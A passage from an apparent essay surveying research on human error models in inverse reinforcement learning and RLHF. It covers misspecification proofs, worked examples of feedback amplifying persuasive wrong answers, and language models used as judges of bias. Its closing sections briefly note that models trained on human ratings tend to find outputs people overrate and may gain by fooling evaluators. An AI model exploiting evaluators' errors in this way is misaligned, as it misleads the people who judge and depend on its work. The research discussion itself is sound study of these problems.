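Shah and his coauthors nevertheless thought that the gain from learning the bias was small compared with the loss from planning with a neural network. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1%, while the learned planner scored 86.9% with known rewards and 88.5% without. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for the version without known rewards, but its full results list that number under a variant that trained the network and the rewards in turn.) This comparison puts the learned planner at a disadvantage, since an optimal demonstrator has no bias to learn. The exact planner averaged 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators, and scored 8.7% when the demonstrator was optimal except for Boltzmann noise. Imprecise planning therefore lowered the score by roughly 10 points,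 while a wrong error model could lower it by more than 80.

Without the near-optimal start, learning failed. The average reward was 2.6% when the network and the rewards changed together and −3.9% when they changed in turn. Yet on new maps with the same rewards but different walls, the version that scored 2.6% predicted between 62% and 73% of each demonstrator's actions, beating every other method on all 12 demonstrators. Christiano had warned that a model could predict behavior well and still have a useless reward function.

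### When the error model is wrong

*Misspecification* means using an error model that doesn't match how the person behaves. Steinhardt and Evans gave an example in a 2017 blog post. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After the procrastinator has waited six days, IRL with a noisy rationality model assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to them than the effort of doing it. If the model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, this probability never becomes high.

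In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far a person can depart from a standard model of human error before IRL goes wrong, even with unlimited data. The weaker of their two criteria for success requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

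A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no departure by either standard. By the weaker standard, noisy rationality tolerates anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action more often than any other, but by the stronger standard it tolerates only a wrong value of β. A third common model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people trade reward against randomness in their behavior. It tolerates only a wrong weight on the randomness by the stronger standard, and Skalse and Abate found no intuitive way to describe what it tolerates by the weaker one.

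These results show exactly when a simple error model is good enough. Random slips do not make the inferred optimal policy wrong as long as the best action is still the most common one. If the temptation account is true, the snack eater's most common choice is not the best one, and noisy rationality fails by both standards.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate γ, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, or wrong dynamics, the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even a nearly correct value does not guarantee a nearly correct result, as they had presumed it would in 2023. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them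 in reverse. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, no limit below 0.5 can be guaranteed for the distance between the learned reward function and the true one. They consider an error of that size very large.

This happens because behavior can't reveal certain parts of a reward function. Suppose we assign every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. A person with discount rate γ behaves as before, because the additions cancel along any path except for a term that depends only on the starting state. If the machine uses a different rate γ′, each step leaves a remainder of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′). If γ is 0.95, γ′ is 0.96 and Φ is 1,000 in some state, the remainder is −10 every time someone enters that state, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

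A wrong model of the dynamics causes similar trouble. If an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, adding 1,000 to the reward for the first and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second leaves the action's expected value unchanged. A machine that assigns the first outcome a 51% chance and the second 49% would overvalue the action by 20.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid them, but the designer would have to be sure that the true one was not among those ruled out. They also proved that no error model in which behavior changes continuously with reward, including noisy rationality, can guarantee a good result if the observed policy is even slightly inaccurate. Some of these failures are minor in practice. If someone picks the snack 50.1% of the time, a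 tiny measurement error is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The scale counts that as a complete error, although the person is almost indifferent, so would lose very little from the wrong choice.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic, though they also proved a worst-case result for actions on a continuous scale, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, they construct a hypothetical person who stays as close as one likes to the assumed error model in every state, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the assumed model only at the actions the machine observed. In their example, if the person has one of a few extreme reward functions,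 the relative likelihood of actions in a tiny window around the observed one rises a billionfold. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this, which seems right.

Under two conditions, they showed that a small error in the model gives only a small error in the reward. If θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

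Here π* is the person's policy, π̃ is the policy the error model predicts for the same reward function, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first condition is that only one reward function fits the data best. The second is that both policies are *strongly log-concave* in the reward numbers, and c measures how strongly. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward has made some action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the second condition, but they think many natural biases satisfy it.

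Hong and colleagues also derived linear bounds on the difference between the two policies when the discount rate or the dynamics are wrong. These bounds don't contradict Skalse and Abate's results, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, which excludes the hidden additions that cause the trouble. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that the distance between two lists of reward numbers doesn't show whether the same behavior is best under both. A linear bound can also be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount rate of 0.98 and an assumed one of 0.99, the bound on the difference between the policies is 400, which allows almost any behavior.

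In all their experiments, small errors in the model came with small errors in the inferred reward, much smaller than the theory allows. The first tests used three gridworlds with a goal of unknown value, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and a 30% chance that a move would go in the wrong direction. The simulated people either underestimated that chance or cared too little about the future. Further tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The machine had to infer the pad's position from the player's actions.

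Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this policy into the error model, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell steadily. This is some of the best evidence that improving an error model helps with real human mistakes. But the system had to infer only one number, and the researchers had built in the assumption that the players wanted to land on the pad.

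### Forgetful people and people who are still learning

Chan and colleagues showed in 2021, as Hong and colleagues note, that an irrational person's behavior can reveal more about their reward than an optimal person's would, when the type of irrationality is known. Two recent papers model errors that neither noise nor a fixed bias describes well.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who reason well from faulty memories. Its simulated user has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to whichever arm of a T-shaped maze contains the same object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. A user with θ = 0 looks once and walks straight to the correct arm. At 0.4, the user stays to look several times, and at 0.7 goes back to check again. At 1, looking doesn't help, so the user guesses.

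The machine is given the user's goal, the layout of the maze and the form that forgetting takes, and has to infer only θ. After 100 steps, the average error in its estimate of θ was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simulated assistant that used these estimates. It mostly did not intervene when users had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful users where to go.

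This reverses goal inference, because the machine starts with the goal and infers the error. The normative assumption is that the user wants only to reach the right arm quickly, so every detour counts as a sign of forgetting. If someone went back because they liked looking at the object, the machine would infer that they had a poor memory. The method could still supply the planner half of a planner-reward pair if a person's memory worked the same way in tasks where their goal was unknown. Zhu and colleagues tested it only on simulated users who forgot in exactly the way the machine's model assumed.

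*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell, is about people who don't yet know what they like. A new user of a film service, for example, might try several genres before discovering that they prefer thrillers. The paper offers proofs and conjectures but no experiments, and it considers two assumptions about how such a person learns.

The first is that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning their average loss compared with the best choice shrinks toward zero. A machine can then find the best action by predicting that the person most wants whatever they did last. Over T steps, the machine loses at most 1 more than the person does while learning. But it can't learn how the other options compare. Someone who always watches thrillers has no regret whether they dislike every other genre or like all genres equally, so the machine can't tell the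 two cases apart, however long it observes them.

Under the second assumption, the person chooses with Boltzmann noise based on estimates of their own rewards, which approach the true values. The machine can then infer the rewards from the long-run frequencies of the person's choices. If the user ends up choosing thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%, then at β = 1 thrillers are worth ln 3.5, or about 1.25, more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than westerns. If the person learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option often enough, the machine's average error provably shrinks toward zero. Similar guarantees for some other measures of error are still only conjectures.

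Both assumptions are normative, because they imply that people eventually choose what is best for them, or at least choose it more often than any other option. This is the near-optimality assumption, but it allows for early mistakes. It seems reasonable for film genres, where people quickly find out whether they enjoyed their choice. It fails for someone who gives in to the temptation to snack as often after ten years as on the first day, and both methods would treat the snack as what that person wants most.

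## 2017 to 2026: human error in the feedback that trains language models

RLHF, which Christiano helped to introduce in 2017, learns from people's judgments of a machine's behavior, whereas inverse reinforcement learning learns from people's own behavior. An evaluator compares two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward function to many such choices, then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Judging work is often easier than doing it, so a model can outperform its evaluators as long as they can recognize good work.

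But a judgment is one more human act, as Armstrong argued about speech, so RLHF needs an error model too. The usual one gives the probability that an evaluator prefers output A to output B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs. This is noisy rationality again, with two options and β = 1, so the formula treats every vote for the worse output as a random slip.

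### A persuasive wrong answer

Suppose a question has a right answer and a wrong but persuasive one, and evaluators prefer the wrong one 70% of the time. The reward function that best fits these votes also predicts 70%, so it scores the wrong answer higher than the right one by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. More votes would make this estimate more precise without correcting the ranking. Skalse and Abate's results imply that the noisy rationality model fails here because the most common choice is not the best one.

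Training then magnifies the evaluators' error rate of seven in ten. Developers usually penalize the language model for drifting from its starting point. With a penalty of weight w, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.85/w). If the model starts out giving both answers equally often and w is 0.1, it ends up giving the wrong answer about 4,800 times for every right one.

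Whether the evaluators made a mistake depends on what their votes are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: evaluators may extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority over the matter. A vote for the wrong answer is clearly a mistake if evaluators are providing evidence about what is true. But if they have the authority to decide how blunt an answer should be, it is hard to say what a mistaken vote would be.

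### What marks a judgment as mistaken

One way to improve the error model is to measure how noisy people are. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked people to pursue a reward function that the machine had also been given, and treated departures from it as mistakes. They chose the rationality level β that best explained people's feedback, fitting it separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They then used the fitted values to infer reward functions that the machine had not been given.

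When simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β produced much better inferences than the usual β = 1. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low, because a machine that overestimates people's rationality treats their mistakes as strong evidence of what they want. Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were shortsighted, but not when they were too optimistic about their chances. In a test with seven real people, fitting β improved inferences from demonstrations, which were difficult to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people got nearly right.

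However, fitting β would not lead the machine to the right answer in the example. If evaluators also prefer wrong answers 70% of the time on the calibration questions, the best fit is β = 0, because noise can at most make their choices random. The machine would learn to ignore these evaluators without learning that they tend to prefer wrong answers.

Some judgments go wrong because evaluators misjudge what the machine can do. Suppose a car can take a fast road along a cliff or a slow road inland. An evaluator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and a car that learns this preference but drives imperfectly may drive off the cliff. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) includes this mistake in its model of human error, in which evaluators judge an action by how well things would go if the machine then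 behaved as they expect.

They tested the idea in a simulated grid with cliffs. A machine that never moved at random scored 7.92 when simulated evaluators knew this, and 3.47 when they believed half its moves were random. When half its moves really were random, it scored −7.36 with evaluators who knew this and −8.45 with evaluators who believed none were. But accurate beliefs weren't always best. When a tenth of its moves were random, it scored 3.11 with evaluators who believed none were and 1.47 with evaluators who knew the true rate.

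Dandekar and colleagues also recruited 259 people to compare videos of a self-driving car. Some first watched the car drive well, and others watched it crash. In the final analysis, which had 46 people in each group, those who had seen it crash preferred cautious driving more often (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video beforehand. Dandekar and colleagues judge evaluators' beliefs against the beliefs that would lead to the best trained machine, a standard they treat as a theoretical reference point and don't propose to compute. In practice, they advise showing evaluators representative samples of the machine's behavior, which corrects the evaluators' beliefs and leaves the method of inference unchanged.

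Another approach gives each judgment its own β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model as a judge to estimate the probability that an evaluator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lowers β toward 0 as that probability rises. Suppose the example has 100 votes, and the judge's estimates give the 70 votes for the persuasive answer a β of 0.1 and the 30 votes for the right answer a β of 0.9. The fitted reward then puts the right answer ahead by about 2. But if the judge also mistakes the persuasive answer for the right one, and the two values of β are swapped, the wrong answer's lead grows from 0.85 to about 3.9.

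The researchers tried this on psychologists' questions with known answers, such as whether a woman described as an activist is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. (The first must be at least as likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.) They marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of their two sets of questions, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, under 2% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the varying β. The varying β scored over 80 points higher than the fixed one on the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most 1 point higher on the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy.

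So the judge's opinion determines which votes count as mistaken. The researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it was consistently wrong. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-running experiments show that people choose less rationally. That defense is fair for questions that logic or arithmetic can settle, but it wouldn't cover the choice between a snack and a salad.

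In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves that it is impossible to tell from votes alone which ones are mistaken. In Xing's error model, the logarithm of the odds that an evaluator picks A is η + βΔ, where Δ is how much better A really is, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default pull toward A, perhaps because it is longer or more fluent. In the example, this sum is 0.85 for the persuasive answer. That answer may really be better by 0.85, with β = 1 and no default pull, but the votes would look the same if it were worse by 1, with β = 0.5 and a default pull of 1.35. If the defaults can take any value, every reward function fits every set of votes, much as Armstrong and Mindermann proved for behavior in general.

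RLHF can learn the wrong ranking even when most evaluators choose the better answer in every pair, because flaws are easier to notice in some comparisons than in others. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Evaluators prefer A to B by 60 to 40, A to C by 60 to 40, and B to C by 88 to 12, because C's flaws are easiest to notice next to B. The fitted reward function then ranks B first. Xing found a faint sign of this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. No single set of scores for the 32 models fits the votes (p = 0.008), but the misfit is small and could also come from pooling different people and questions.

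Xing recommends recording more than the vote, such as how long people take to choose. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their response times contained information about the size of the difference that was almost entirely missing from their choices. Response times might help distinguish a near tie from a large difference that people overlooked. They may help less when a fluent answer has misled someone, since that person could well choose it quickly.

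A robot can also look for signs that people have overlooked something while teaching it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, and reliably keeps the mug away from a laptop but not from people. The person may not care how close the mug gets to people, but the robot treats this as an oversight because a language model, given a description of the task, rates that distance as relevant. The robot then asks the person to compare two movements that differ in that distance, and tells them what to look at. In simulations, choosing questions this way improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

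### Language models as a source of normative assumptions

Both Merker's robot and the bias judge rely on a language model to identify mistakes. There is a good case for this, because language models learn from text in which people constantly judge what they and others do. People write about "giving in" to a snack but hardly ever to a salad, and they apologize, express regret and explain what they meant to do. These judgments are the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behavior. A model that has learned them could select the sensible planner-reward pair over the degenerate ones without anyone writing down a theory of rationality. This is consistent with the theorem, because a designer who uses the model still assumes that people are mostly right about what counts as a mistake.

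The reply is that a model of human judgment inherits the errors in that judgment. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the gamble that pays more on average. The correlation for people's real choices was 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what people had done.

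In a second task, the models inferred what someone liked from what they chose, and GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's inferences. It had learned how people interpret one another, including their habit of overestimating each other's rationality. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating rationality is more damaging than underestimating it.

Larger models avoid some human errors. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on questions that psychologists had designed to expose biases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. But on questions about preferences, the larger and newer models answered more like people. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, and the older Claude 2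 gave it to one.

Better models therefore seem to partly separate mistakes from preferences, correcting people's errors about facts but keeping their attitudes to risk. Some of those attitudes are hard to defend, though. Most people given $1,000 would rather gain another $500 for certain than take an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. Yet most people given $2,000 would rather take an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing than lose $500 for certain. Both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Bini and colleagues suspect that RLHF is part of the reason larger models answer preference questions more like people.

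Calling something a mistake may not stop a model from copying it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 about two currencies of equal value, and said that people prefer 12 units of one to 11 units of the other. This shows only that people like having more money, but the models then favored the first currency in their own choices. In another study, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The stronger the effect in the research, the more loss-averse the models' own answers were, even though the text presented loss aversion as a bias. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers instructed the models to use only the information provided, which arguably meant copying it. The currency result is more worrying, since the models inferred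 a preference from behavior that didn't reveal one.

Other tests check whether models can infer goals at all. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models had to infer a person's hidden goals from their plan in tasks such as stacking blocks, with varied success. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro identified about 63% of the simpler preferences and 52% of those about sequences of steps. Given demonstrations of washing fruit before cutting it, the model often left out the washing. If a model misses such an obvious habit, it is unlikely to judge reliably whether a habit is a mistake.

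### Predicting people and surpassing experts

In 2015, Christiano expected that ordinary progress in AI would probably allow systems to predict human behavior fairly well and match expert performance. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) notes that prediction has improved, but that a model can match people's choices without making them in the same way. Models are also weak at predicting which goals people will set themselves. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues found that people explored gradually and differed from one another. They also tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most either stuck to the first solution they found or performed poorly.

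RLHF can make models worse at predicting people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart's *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared 120 *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, with versions of the same models after further training, typically including human feedback. Across 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The further-trained models did better on lotteries and one-round games. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that feedback teaches models the behavior people approve of, whereas people in longer games bluff and retaliate. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) similarly finds that optimizing for people's preferences makes a model cover less of what people write.

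The differences between the two versions of a model might serve as a crude error model, because they show where people act in ways they don't endorse. But an action people don't endorse isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who retaliates in a bargaining game may have lost their temper, or may be sensibly protecting their interests in the next round.

AI's expert performance has gone well beyond what Christiano forecast, most clearly in mathematics. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people could know the proof was right without modeling mathematicians' mistakes.

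This result doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which was about machines that get their goals from human behavior, because a proof checker supplies the goal directly. The checker rejects invalid proofs however persuasive they are, so a model trained against it gains nothing by fooling people. The result shows how far AI can surpass experts when it has a reliable test of success, but it isn't evidence that AI can work out a goal for which no such test exists.

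Designing a city is still such a goal. A model trained on people's judgments of city plans learns to produce plans they rate highly, and as it gets better at this, it becomes more likely to find plans they overrate. Christiano's alternative of predicting what people would conclude after long deliberation might reduce these errors, but no proof checker could confirm the prediction. Even in mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes a formal statement. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended and whether it was worth proving.
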